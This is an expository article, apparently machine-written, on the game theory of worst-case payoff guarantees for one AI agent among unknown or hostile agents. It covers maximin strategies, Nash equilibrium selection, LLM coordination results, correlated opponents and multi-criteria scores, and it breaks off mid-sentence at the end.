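# Worst-case guarantees for one AI agent among unknown or adversarial agents

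## What it means to guarantee a payoff against unknown agents

A worst-case guarantee for an agent is a lower limit on its expected payoff that holds whatever the agents around it do. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. It has a practical use now that AI agents (software systems that act towards a goal with little supervision) work beside agents from other developers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coding tools in which agents running on different companies' language models write a program together, and self-driving cars from rival firms that have to share a road. In these settings, a developer controls only one agent, called the designated agent, and may know little about how the others choose, what they are for,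 or whether somebody has turned one of them against the designated agent.

### Agents, actions and payoffs

Suppose two delivery robots from different companies reach a doorway wide enough for one. Each can yield or go. If both yield, they sort it out after a short pause. If only one yields, it waits longer and the other loses no time. If both go, they collide. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. In each cell below, the first number is the designated agent's payoff and the second is the other robot's.

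| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Designated agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Designated agent goes | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a game of this kind by its agents, the actions available to each agent, and a payoff function for each agent that assigns a number to every combination of actions. An agent's strategy can be a single action, called a pure strategy, or a probability distribution over its actions, called a mixed strategy. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent.

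With mixed strategies, the payoff becomes an expected payoff, which is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the designated agent goes with probability 1/4 and the other robot goes with probability 1/2. The cells of the table, read row by row, then have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so the designated agent's expected payoff is (3×3 + 3×1 + 4 − 10)/8 = 0.75.

Payoffs here are utilities, which need not be proportional to money. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown note, most people would take a sure payment of nearly a million dollars over an even chance of two million. The payoffs in a table must already reflect such attitudes to risk, or a higher expected payoff would not always be better. So a guaranteed minimum expected payoff protects against a collision only to the extent that the −10 reflects how bad a collision is.

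### The floor of a strategy

Write x₁ for the designated agent's strategy, x₋₁ for the strategies of all the others together, and u₁ for the designated agent's expected payoff. The floor of x₁ is the lowest value that u₁ can take while the agent keeps to x₁:

floor(x₁) = min u₁(x₁, x₋₁), over every x₋₁.

*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) calls this quantity the safety level value of a strategy. In the doorway game, the floor of an action is the smallest payoff in its row, so yielding has a floor of 1 and going has a floor of −10. Going with probability 1/4 has an expected payoff of 3.25 against a robot that yields and −1.75 against one that goes, so its floor is −1.75.

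Mixing lowers the floor in Chicken, but it can raise it in other games. Tennenholtz discusses a game from the economist Robert Aumann in which the designated agent's first action gives it 2 or 4, depending on what the other agent does, and its second action gives it 6 or 0. The floors of the two actions are therefore 2 and 0. If the agent picks the first action with probability 3/4, its expected payoff is 3 whatever the other agent does, though it can still get 0 in a single encounter. If the other agent could see the result of the random draw before acting, it could hold the designated agent to 2 after the first action and 0 after the second, for an average of 1.5.

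The same idea can describe a whole profile. A profile x∗ meets the floor condition for the designated agent if

u₁(x₁∗, x₋₁) ≥ u₁(x∗) for every x₋₁.

As long as the designated agent keeps to its part of x∗, nothing the others do instead can bring its expected payoff below what x∗ gives it. The payoff at x∗ is then exactly the floor of x₁∗. (Berge equilibrium, a concept easy to confuse with this one, has the inequality the other way round: the others cannot *raise* the agent's payoff.)

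In "every x₋₁", x₋₁ stands for all the other agents at once, so the condition must hold even when several of them deviate together. Suppose the designated agent leaves copies of a file with two other agents, and gets 5 if at least one copy survives and 0 if none does. If both agents keep their copies, the payoff is 5, and it stays at 5 if either one deletes its copy. A developer who tests deviations one agent at a time would therefore conclude that the 5 is safe. But if both delete their copies, the payoff is 0, so the floor is 0 and the profile in which both keep their copies fails the condition. *Maxmin Strategies*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines the worst case in this joint sense, with all the other players doing the greatest harm they can.

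Even if the other agents secretly coordinate their random choices, they cannot push the designated agent's expected payoff below its lowest value against any single combination of their actions. The expected payoff is an average over those combinations, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. So it is enough to check the combinations of pure strategies. There are finitely many, but the number can be large, since ten other agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

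### What Nash equilibrium protects against

Most of game theory starts from a different concept. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a profile at which each agent's strategy maximises its own payoff while the strategies of the others stay fixed. He proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, if mixed strategies count. For the designated agent the requirement is

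u₁(x₁, x₋₁∗) ≤ u₁(x∗) for every x₁.

The Nash equilibrium condition considers changes only in the designated agent's strategy, while the floor condition considers changes only in the other agents' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, the designated agent could not have done better by changing its strategy, provided the others played theirs. The equilibrium condition does not guarantee the agent any payoff if one of the others does something else.

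The doorway game has four pure profiles, and between them they show every combination of the two properties.

- When the designated agent goes and the other yields, the profile is a Nash equilibrium and pays the designated agent 4. The floor condition fails, since the other robot can turn the 4 into −10 by going.
- When the designated agent yields and the other goes, the profile is a Nash equilibrium and also meets the floor condition, at a payoff of 1. It is a saddle point of u₁, a pair of strategies at which one side cannot raise the payoff and the other cannot lower it.
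- When both go, the floor condition holds, because no change by the other robot could make −10 any worse. This is not a Nash equilibrium, and nobody would want the guarantee.
- When both yield, neither property holds.

The collision case shows that a secure payoff can still be terrible, since meeting the floor condition means only that the payoff is secure. A developer also wants a strategy whose floor is high. The highest floor that the designated agent can secure by its own choice is called the maximin value, or security level.

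Mixed equilibria do not remove the difficulty. In Aumann's game, the only Nash equilibrium has both agents choosing evenly between their two actions, and it pays the designated agent 3. But the even mix guarantees only 2, while the 3/4 mix guarantees 3. Tennenholtz concludes that an agent can be in real danger if it adopts an equilibrium strategy, since the others may fail to play theirs, if only because of machine failure. He still considers Nash equilibrium the most powerful tool for predicting what agents will do, and objects only to using it to choose one agent's strategy when the designer wants a guarantee.

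### Two developers, two equilibria

An agent can also get a bad payoff when every agent follows an equilibrium strategy. Chicken has two pure equilibria, one in which the designated agent goes and one in which the other robot does. If each company works out the equilibria separately and builds its robot for the one in which its own robot goes, the robots will collide, even though each plays its part of a Nash equilibrium.

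This can happen even if neither company is greedy. One company might program its robots so that the eastbound robot goes and the westbound one yields, while the other company does the reverse. Each rule is an equilibrium, and robots from the same company never collide and get an average payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. But when an eastbound robot from the first company meets a westbound robot from the second, both go, and when the directions are swapped, both yield. If these two cases are equally common, the average payoff is (−10 + 3)/2 = −3.5, and neither company would find the problem by testing its own robots against each other.

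This is the equilibrium selection problem. Nash noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that different equilibria of one game can give the agents different payoffs. His 1951 paper calls a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that an agent can swap its strategy for one from another equilibrium and the profile remains an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, always meet this condition. One of his unsolvable examples has no conflict of interest. Two players get 1 each if they choose matching actions and −10 each if they do not, so either match is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different equilibrium, both get −10.

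Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not single one out. Developers who build agents separately, without coordinating, have no other shared rule for choosing one, so they may choose differently. Unless the game's equilibria are interchangeable, the resulting profile need not be an equilibrium. Using the same algorithm does not by itself solve this problem. In *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), a pursuer and an evader run the same planning method separately. The pursuer settles on a local equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, and the evader settles on one in which it turns left.

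The claim that developers have no other shared rule is the easiest step to dispute. People often pick the same equilibrium without talking because one option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a salience score for each equilibrium, and language models can reason in the same way. In a transcript from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a model that has to match an unseen partner on one of two equally good standards, Alpha or Beta, chooses Alpha because it comes first in the alphabet. There are also formal selection rules, such as the general solution that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points to this solution but notes that agents may prefer different equilibria. A selection rule also helps only if the other developers adopt it.

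How well salience helps players coordinate is partly an empirical question, and the results so far are not encouraging. Hayler and colleagues tested language models in a small cooperative game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light to signal to her partner Bob, which doesn't affect their reward, remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a joint reward of 1. Bob can guess the animal, which adds 10 to the pair's reward if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5. The light can stand for either animal and works perfectly if the players share the convention. Without a shared convention, removing the wall is the sensible choice and yields 5. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took "light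 on = dog" to be the natural reading.

GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75% without that information. Two much smaller models found the sensible policy, and results for newer frontier models were mixed, so more capable models do not reliably coordinate better.

The "safe" 5 in this game, however, depends on Bob wanting the pair to win. If a hostile Bob sees the animal and names the wrong one, Alice gets −15. The only payoff she can guarantee against every possible Bob is the 1 for ending the game.

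Being copies of the same model helps agents in some games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played single-round games without communication and scored above the Nash baseline in most two-player games. But open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) scored below it in anti-coordination games such as Chicken, where the agents need to choose different actions.

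### Ignorance of strategies, of aims and of payoffs

"Unknown agents" can mean several things, and they affect the floor very differently.

The floor is the minimum payoff over everything the other agents might do, so it holds even when their strategies are unknown, but it may be low. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) calls a strategy robust if it guarantees coordination whatever the other agent chooses, and describes situations in which neither of two rational agents has such a strategy. Nash's matching game is one example. The best one player can do alone is mix evenly, which gives a floor of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5.

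Not knowing the other agents' aims doesn't affect the floor, because u₁ is the only payoff function in the formula, but it is a serious problem for equilibrium analysis. The standard extension, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, gives each agent a private type and, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, assumes that the distribution of types is common knowledge. Developers who have never communicated have little reason to assume the same distribution.

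Knowing something about the other agents' aims can still improve the guarantee. Tennenholtz analyzes a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and each bidder's valuation is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A bidder facing many rivals can secure about 1/e, or 37%, of its equilibrium payoff whatever bidding rules they follow, provided that no rival bids more than its own valuation. If rivals would overpay just to shut the bidder out, its guaranteed payoff is zero.

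Ignorance of the payoffs is the most damaging, because the guarantee is calculated from them. Suppose an oncoming robot tends to clip one that has yielded, so the true payoff in that cell is −2 instead of 1. Yielding is still the best the designated agent can do, but it guarantees only −2, and a developer who relies on the table will overstate the guarantee by 3. An incomplete list of actions does similar harm, because the minimum covers only the actions the developer included, and an adversary has no reason to limit itself to those.

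What is the highest payoff one agent can guarantee by its own choice, and do Berge–Pareto equilibria or scores that combine several criteria help it secure that payoff? How much of the guarantee remains when the payoffs are estimated from data? What more could the agent count on if its developer made limited assumptions about the other agents, or if the agents interacted repeatedly?

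## Saddle points and the maximin value

A developer can find the highest payoff its agent can secure by treating all the others as one opponent whose only aim is to make u₁ low. Assuming they are hostile does not change the floor, even though they may have other aims, because the floor is already the minimum payoff over everything they could do. The problem is then a two-person zero-sum game in which the agent gets u₁ and the imaginary opponent gets −u₁. Mathematicians have had a theory of such games since the 1920s.

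Let y stand for the opponent's strategy, a probability distribution over combinations of the others' actions. A pair (x₁∗, y∗) is a saddle point if

u₁(x₁, y∗) ≤ u₁(x₁∗, y∗) ≤ u₁(x₁∗, y) for every x₁ and every y.

The right-hand inequality is the floor condition, which guarantees the agent at least v = u₁(x₁∗, y∗) if it plays x₁∗. Under the left-hand inequality, no strategy earns the agent more than v against y∗. Since the opponent could play y∗, no strategy can have a floor above v, so v is the maximin value. The collision in the doorway game meets the floor condition at −10 but fails the left-hand inequality.

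### The minimax theorem

Whether a saddle point exists depends on the maximin and minimax values. The maximin value is what the agent gets if it commits to a strategy first and the opponent replies with the most harmful y. The minimax value is what the agent gets if the opponent commits first and the agent replies as well as it can. The agent does at least as well when it knows the opponent's strategy before choosing its own, so the maximin value is never above the minimax value.

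John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal:

max over x₁ of min over y of u₁(x₁, y) = min over y of max over x₁ of u₁(x₁, y).

If one side plays a maximin strategy and the other plays a minimax strategy, the pair is a saddle point. The theorem applies to every game with finitely many actions, provided both sides can mix. It can fail when there are infinitely many actions. For example, if each side names a whole number and the higher one wins, whoever commits to a strategy first will almost certainly lose, even if that strategy is mixed.

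The theorem does not require the real game to be zero-sum. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) applies it to general games by pairing one player's payoff function with its negative.

### Computing a maximin strategy

A linear programme is a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, and fast algorithms exist for it. Let p(a) be the probability with which the designated agent takes action a. The programme for its maximin strategy is:

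maximise v, subject to

Σₐ p(a) u₁(a, b) ≥ v for every combination b of the others' actions,

p(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and Σₐ p(a) = 1.

Each constraint of the first kind requires an expected payoff of at least v against one combination b. The largest v that satisfies all of them is the maximin value. The opponent's corresponding programme finds the probabilities over b that minimise the agent's best payoff. The two values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming, as Hansen, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*.

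Take a game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven borrow from John Harsanyi. These are the designated agent's payoffs:

| | Other plays Left | Other plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Designated agent plays Top | 3 | 0 |
| Designated agent plays Bottom | 1 | 2 |

If the agent plays Top with probability p, it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Right. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they meet, at p = 1/4, which gives a maximin value of 3/2. If the opponent plays Left with probability q, the agent expects 3q from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, and these meet at q = 1/2, again at 3/2. The saddle point is therefore Top with probability 1/4 against an even mix of Left and Right.

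The maximin calculation did not use the other agent's payoffs, but a Nash equilibrium depends on them. In Harsanyi's game, those payoffs are 1 and 2 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row. At the only equilibrium, the designated agent plays Top with probability 4/5, because that makes the other agent indifferent between Left and Right. A developer who mistook the 4 for a 1 would compute 1/2 instead of 4/5, but the maximin strategy would stay at 1/4.

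As in Aumann's game, the equilibrium gives the designated agent its maximin value, here 3/2, but the equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that this strategy yields only 0.4 if the other agent switches to Right.

An agent needs only its own payoffs to compute a maximin strategy, so it can use the method among strangers, provided that those payoffs are accurate and that a single number can express how well the agent did. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a mixed Nash equilibrium, even with two players. But the table can be enormous when there are many other agents.

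### Pure saddle points, and who sees the draw

Some games have a saddle point in pure strategies, which is an entry in the payoff table that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Such an entry exists exactly when the highest row minimum equals the lowest column maximum. In the doorway game, it is the payoff of 1 that the agent gets when it yields and the other robot goes. Harsanyi's game has no such entry. Its row minima are 0 and 1, so the most that a pure strategy can guarantee the agent is 1. Its column maxima are 3 and 2, so an agent that knows the opponent's pure strategy can always get at least 2.

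Mixing closes that gap, but, as in Aumann's game, only if the opponent cannot see which action was drawn before choosing its own. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the exact probabilities. An opponent that sees the action can reply to Top with Right and to Bottom with Left, so an agent that plays Top with probability 1/4 averages 3/4. The agent would then do better to play Bottom every time and get 1. More generally, an agent whose action is visible gets an average of its row minima, which cannot exceed the highest of them, so mixing can no longer raise its guarantee. In this game, hiding the action raises the agent's guarantee from 1 to 3/2.

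A software agent usually draws its random numbers from a generator that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence. An opponent with a copy of the agent, its inputs and its seed could run the copy first and learn the action without observing the agent itself. The value of 3/2 therefore depends on keeping the randomness private, a condition that a payoff table does not show.

### Several opponents

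So far y has been any distribution over combinations of the others' actions, including those they could produce only by coordinating their random choices. Allowing this coordination can matter a great deal, but only when there are two or more opponents.

Bavly and Peretz (2019) give a small example in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*. Three agents each choose A or B. The designated agent gets −1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. If it chooses A with probability p, the others can reduce its expected payoff to −p by both choosing A, or to −(1 − p) by both choosing B. Its best guarantee comes from choosing each option with probability 1/2, so its maximin value is −1/2.

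The other agents can force an expected loss of exactly 1/2 on the designated agent by sharing a coin flip it can't see and both playing A on heads and B on tails. The designated agent's expected loss is then 1/2 whichever option it chooses. The others' joint strategy and the designated agent's even mix form a saddle point.

Now suppose the two opponents randomise independently, choosing A with probabilities q and r. The designated agent's expected loss is qr from option A and (1 − q)(1 − r) from option B, and if it knows q and r it picks the option with the smaller loss. The product of the two losses is q(1 − q) × r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller loss is never more than 1/4. Independent opponents therefore cannot push an agent that knows q and r below −1/4. The maximin value is still −1/2, and since the two numbers differ, no saddle point exists. Von Neumann's proof does not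 apply because it requires an opponent that can average its strategies. Averaging "both play A" with "both play B" produces the hidden coin, which two agents cannot reproduce by randomising separately.

The designated agent cannot count on −1/4 even if its developer has established that the others cannot coordinate. Two agents that both always play A are independent in the required sense, and the guarantee has to hold against them. To be certain of doing better than −1/2, the agent would have to know how often each of the others plays A. *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to the minmax payoff?* (Gossner and Hörner, 2006) assumes this knowledge when it defines the minmax payoff as the lowest payoff to which independent opponents can hold a player who correctly foresees their strategies.

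Independence is also hard to establish. Gossner and Hörner describe the same game as two lovers trying to meet while a chaperone tries to be in the right place to stop them. They show that if the chaperone receives no signal before choosing, any statistical dependence between the lovers' signals lets them do better than 1/4. Suppose the two other agents each follow a fair coin, and the coins agree 60% of the time. They then both play A with probability 0.3 and both play B with probability 0.3, so the designated agent gets −0.3 whichever option it picks. These coins share only about 0.03 bits of mutual information, the measure Bavly and Peretz use, compared with 1 bit for a fully shared coin. Even such weak dependence can therefore do a fifth of the extra damage that full coordination would do.

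Game theorists usually study this situation from the attackers' side. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) started a line of work on teams whose members share a payoff and face a single adversary but cannot correlate their strategies. Here the designated agent is the adversary and the team's payoff is −u₁. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), each member has a separate mixed strategy, and these strategies together maximize the team's worst expected payoff. That payoff is 1/4 in the three-agent game. With enough communication, the team gets 1/2, the value of the two-player zero-sum game.

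*Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) reports a result by Schulman and Vazirani that a team can lose as much as (1 − V)(1 − m^(1−k)) by not correlating, where V is the value with correlation, k is the number of team members and m is the geometric mean of their numbers of actions. For V = 1/2, k = 2 and m = 2, this gives 1/4, which is the gap above. As the team grows, the second factor approaches 1.

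The designated agent's maximin strategy is easier to compute than the payoff to which independent opponents could hold it. Hansen and colleagues observe that the same linear programme gives the strategy for any number of opponents, while even approximating the payoff is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In one of their examples, where every payoff is 0 or 1, independent opponents can hold the agent to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, while the linear programme gives a maximin value of 1/3.

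A developer who plans for coordinated attackers therefore keeps the full guarantee in a single encounter, and also gets the version of the problem that a computer can solve.

### The charge of excessive caution

Most agents are not trying to hurt the designated agent. *Safe Equilibrium*, a paper from a workshop on multi-agent security, argues that a maximin strategy leads to "exceedingly conservative play" because it guards against opponents who attack even when doing so is against their own interest.

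The maximin strategy can give up a lot of expected payoff. Suppose an agent can do a task alone for a payoff of 1, or delegate it to an unknown agent for a payoff of 10 if that agent does the work and −1 if it sabotages it. The maximin strategy is to work alone. If the other agent is honest 95% of the time, delegating has an expected payoff of 9.45, which is 8.45 more than working alone. Delegating has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of honesty exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The maximin strategy doesn't depend on this probability, so it would be the same even if every agent the developer had ever encountered had been honest.

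The drawback of maximin is subtler in Harsanyi's game. The maximin strategy earns 3/2 whether the other agent plays Left or Right, so it still earns only 3/2 against an agent that always plays Left, where Top would earn 3.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven dispute that caution is costly in general. They compare pairs of maximin players with pairs of Nash players, and one of their examples uses only pure strategies. The game looks the same from both sides, so a table of one player's payoffs is enough:

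| | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Player plays y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Player plays z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to play y, which gives them 5 each. The row minima for x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so the cautious action is z, and two cautious players get 6 each. If one player knows the other will play z, their best response is x, which gives them 7 and the cautious player 8.

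This answers the claim that caution always loses, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven set out to refute. It is much weaker support for caution among strangers, because the 6 depends on the other agent also being cautious. Against an agent that plays y, the cautious agent gets 4, when playing y would have earned it 5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that in games with two actions each, mutual maximin play can never give both players more than every Nash equilibrium does. Across all symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, neither rule does better on balance. So the delegation case stands, and how much an agent loses by being cautious depends on the game and the other agents in it.

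It is better to treat the maximin value v as a baseline than to insist on the strategy that secures it. Every Nash equilibrium gives the agent at least v, because the agent's equilibrium strategy is a best reply and so gets at least as much as a maximin strategy would against the same opponents. A proposed outcome that gives the agent less than v is hard to defend, since the agent could have secured v whatever the others did.

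The baseline is much harder to meet if the developer applies it to a strategy instead of an outcome. An equilibrium outcome gives a player at least v, but the equilibrium strategy may guarantee far less, as the 0.4 in Harsanyi's game shows. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a larger game with two pure equilibria in which each player can guarantee 2, but they each average only 1.75 if both choose at random between their two equilibrium actions. By definition, only maximin strategies guarantee the baseline. A developer who picks any other strategy gives up part of the guarantee for a higher payoff in likelier cases. In the delegation example, the guarantee falls by 2 points, from 1 to −1, in exchange for a likely gain of more than 8. Many developers would accept that trade, but they need both numbers to make an informed choice.

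### Efficiency bounds that miss the baseline

Some well-known guarantees for multi-agent systems do not meet even the weaker test. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that the agents could achieve together. Researchers often bound it by showing that a game is smooth. Write C for total cost, cᵢ for agent i's cost and s∗ for the best profile. The game is smooth if, for every profile s,

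Σᵢ cᵢ(sᵢ∗, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s∗) + μC(s).

At an equilibrium s, no agent can lower its cost by switching to its part of s∗, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s∗). If agents share resources whose costs rise linearly with use, the bound is 5/2. Researchers call any state within such a bound approximately optimal, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the approximately optimal set can include states in which every agent does worse than its safety level, which is what it could secure alone. In their games, each of N agents chooses one of several identical resources, and every agent using a resource incurs a loss of x^d, where x is the number of agents using it. The shortfall from the safety level can grow in proportion to N^d.

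Suppose ten agents each choose one of two servers, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. The optimum is an even split, where each agent's cost is 5 and the total is 50. If all ten choose the same server, each agent's cost is 10 and the total is 100. That is twice the optimum, which is within the bound of 5/2, so the outcome counts as approximately optimal. Yet any agent could have chosen its server by a coin flip and had an expected cost of 5.5, whatever the other nine did.

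The pile-up is not a Nash equilibrium, since an agent could reduce its cost to 1 by moving to the empty server. It therefore does not contradict the rule that equilibria meet the baseline. The bound's weakness is that it limits the total cost, so a developer responsible for one of the ten agents cannot use it to determine that agent's guarantee.

Piliouras and colleagues also show that in these games, the equilibrium in which every agent mixes evenly over all the resources leaves each agent no better off than if the others were independent attackers. Each of the ten agents has an expected cost of 5.5, even though all of them want to avoid crowding. If costs rise faster than linearly with load, coordinated attackers can do more harm than independent ones. With three agents, two servers and a cost equal to the square of the load, the even mix gives each agent an expected cost of 4.5, but two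 agents that always crowd onto the same randomly chosen server can raise the third agent's expected cost to 5.

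## Combining several criteria into one score

The linear programme for a maximin strategy needs a single number in each cell of the payoff table. But developers often judge an agent by several criteria, such as whether it finished the task, what it spent and how much harm it avoided, and may have no agreed rate for trading one against another. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley raised this problem in 1959. Hamel and Löhne (2017) recount in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* that he had in mind payoffs of men, ships and money, "whose relative values cannot be ascertained".

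Suppose the designated agent has K criteria, and let u₁ᵏ(x₁, y) be its expected payoff on criterion k when it plays x₁ and the others play y. A scalarisation combines these K payoffs into one score, and the methods for a single payoff then give a guarantee for that score. The choice of scalarisation determines what this guarantee implies for any one criterion.

### The weighted sum and the worst criterion

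Suppose the designated agent has two actions and two criteria. Both numbers in each cell are its own payoffs, the first on criterion 1 and the second on criterion 2.

| | Others play L | Others play R |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Action b | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The most familiar scalarisation is the weighted sum, Σₖ wₖu₁ᵏ, with positive weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, action a scores an average of 5 whatever the others do and action b scores 4, so the maximin strategy is a. But a guarantees only 0 on each criterion, because the others can hold criterion 1 to 0 by playing R, or criterion 2 to 0 by playing L.

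The alternative is to score a strategy by its worst criterion. Set a target tₖ for each criterion and take the smallest margin over target:

minₖ (u₁ᵏ − tₖ).

If the agent misses some targets, the score is minus the largest shortfall. Operations researchers call such a score a Germeier convolution, after the Soviet mathematician Yuri Germeier. Some use it to combine the gains of several agents instead of the criteria of one. With both targets at 0, action a can score as little as 0 and action b always scores 4. Mixing the two actions does not help, because if the agent plays a with probability p, the others can push either criterion down to 4 − 4p. The best strategy is to always play b, which guarantees at least 4 on each criterion.

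Either answer can be right, depending on what the criteria measure. If they are revenues in two markets and the same company collects both, an average of 5 is better than an average of 4. But if they are task success and harm avoided, a developer who picks option a lets the other agents ruin whichever of the two they like.

A guaranteed weighted sum says something about a single criterion only if the developer knows how high the other criteria can go. If the sum is at least V and criterion j can never exceed Mⱼ, then

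u₁ᵏ ≥ (V − Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼMⱼ)/wₖ.

For action a this gives (5 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 0, so either criterion could be 0 even though the average is 5.

The weights are also a poor guide to how well each criterion is protected. With weight w on criterion 1, action a guarantees a score equal to the smaller of 10w and 10(1 − w), which exceeds b's guaranteed score of 4 only when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who weights the criteria equally therefore chooses a, which protects neither criterion. Putting 70% of the weight on criterion 1 would lead the developer to choose b, the balanced action.

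### An opponent who also picks the criterion

The agent can maximise its worst expected criterion by treating the choice of criterion as part of an imaginary opponent's move. This handles the difficulty that the smallest of several expectations, unlike their sum, is not itself an expectation. The opponent chooses a pair (k, c), where k is a criterion and c is a combination of the others' actions, and the agent's payoff is its margin on criterion k against c. To minimise the expected payoff, the opponent picks the pair with the smallest expected margin, and that margin is the worst-criterion score in the worst case.

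The result is an ordinary zero-sum game with finitely many actions. It has one row for each action of the agent and one column for each pair, so by the minimax theorem it has a saddle point in mixed strategies. The linear programme is the same as for a single payoff, except that the payoff constraints become

Σᵢ p(i) u₁ᵏ(i, c) − tₖ ≥ v for every criterion k and every combination c,

where p(i) is the probability of the agent's action i. There are K times as many of these constraints as with one criterion. The value v is the highest margin that the agent can guarantee on all its criteria at once, so the developer's targets are jointly achievable exactly when v is at least 0.

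In the first example, b is a pure solution, but in general the agent has to mix. Suppose it can guard one of two data stores, and an intruder who cannot see which one it guards attacks one of them. The attack succeeds only if the store is unguarded. Criterion k is 1 if store k survives and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is that store's survival probability. If the agent guards store 1 with probability p, the floors are p for store 1 and 1 − p for store 2. With equal targets, the best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees that each store survives with probability at least 1/2. At the saddle point, the imaginary opponent tosses a fair coin and either attacks store 1 and counts store 1, or attacks store 2 and counts store 2.

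The same coin flip must determine both the attack and the criterion that counts. If the intruder chose only the probability q of attacking store 1, and the agent knew q, the agent could guard store 1 with probability q. Each store would then survive with probability 1 − q(1 − q), which is at least 3/4. The agent's maximin value is still 1/2, so this game has no saddle point. As in the three-agent game with the hidden coin, the gap closes only if the opponent can link its choices, here the attack and the criterion.

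Kreines, Novikova and Pospelova (2020), in *Multicriteria Competitive Games as Models in Operations Research*, call an opponent who needs to damage only one criterion an antagonist, and compare facing one to defending against an attack. The agent controls neither the others' actions nor which criterion the antagonist damages. They distinguish the antagonist from a zero-sum opponent, who has the reversed payoffs but, like the agent, cares about all of them. The two opponents are the same when there is only one criterion but lead to different results when there are several, so a developer has to decide which one the guarantee should cover. For unknown agents, the antagonist is the safer assumption.

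### Pareto-optimal security strategies

The worst-criterion score relies on targets, but a developer without targets or weights can still rule out wasteful strategies by comparing floors criterion by criterion. Ghose and Prasad (1989) introduced the concept of a Pareto-optimal security strategy, which is a strategy for which no alternative has floors at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. In the first example, playing a with probability p gives a floor of 4 − 4p on both criteria, so always playing b is the only such strategy. In the data-store game, raising one floor always lowers the other, so every strategy qualifies, even one that never guards store 2.

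Acosta-Ortega and Rafels, in *Security Strategies and Equilibria in Multiobjective Matrix Games*, work through one of Ghose and Prasad's own games:

| | Others play L | Others play R |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Bottom | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

For criterion 1 alone, the maximin strategy plays Top with probability 1/3 and guarantees 2/3. For criterion 2 alone, it plays Top with probability 2/3 and guarantees −2/3. Acosta-Ortega and Rafels prove that when each side has two actions, the Pareto-optimal security strategies are all those between the lowest and highest single-criterion maximin probabilities, which here means playing Top with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3.

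An equally weighted sum gives a strategy outside that interval. The averages are 0 and 1/2 in the top row and −1/2 and 0 in the bottom row, so the maximin strategy for the sum is to play Top every time. That strategy has floors of 0 and −1, and playing Top with probability 2/3 instead raises both, to 1/3 and −2/3. The weighted sum therefore gives the developer a higher guaranteed average but a lower guaranteed payoff on each criterion.

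Weights can still identify every Pareto-optimal security strategy if the opponent may attack each criterion separately. Let yₖ be the strategy the opponent uses against criterion k. A strategy x₁ is Pareto-optimal in this sense if and only if there are positive weights αₖ, adding up to 1, for which x₁ maximises

Σₖ αₖ min u₁ᵏ(x₁, yₖ), with a separate minimum over each yₖ.

This is simply the weighted sum of the floors. In the ordinary weighted sum, the opponent has to use one common strategy y:

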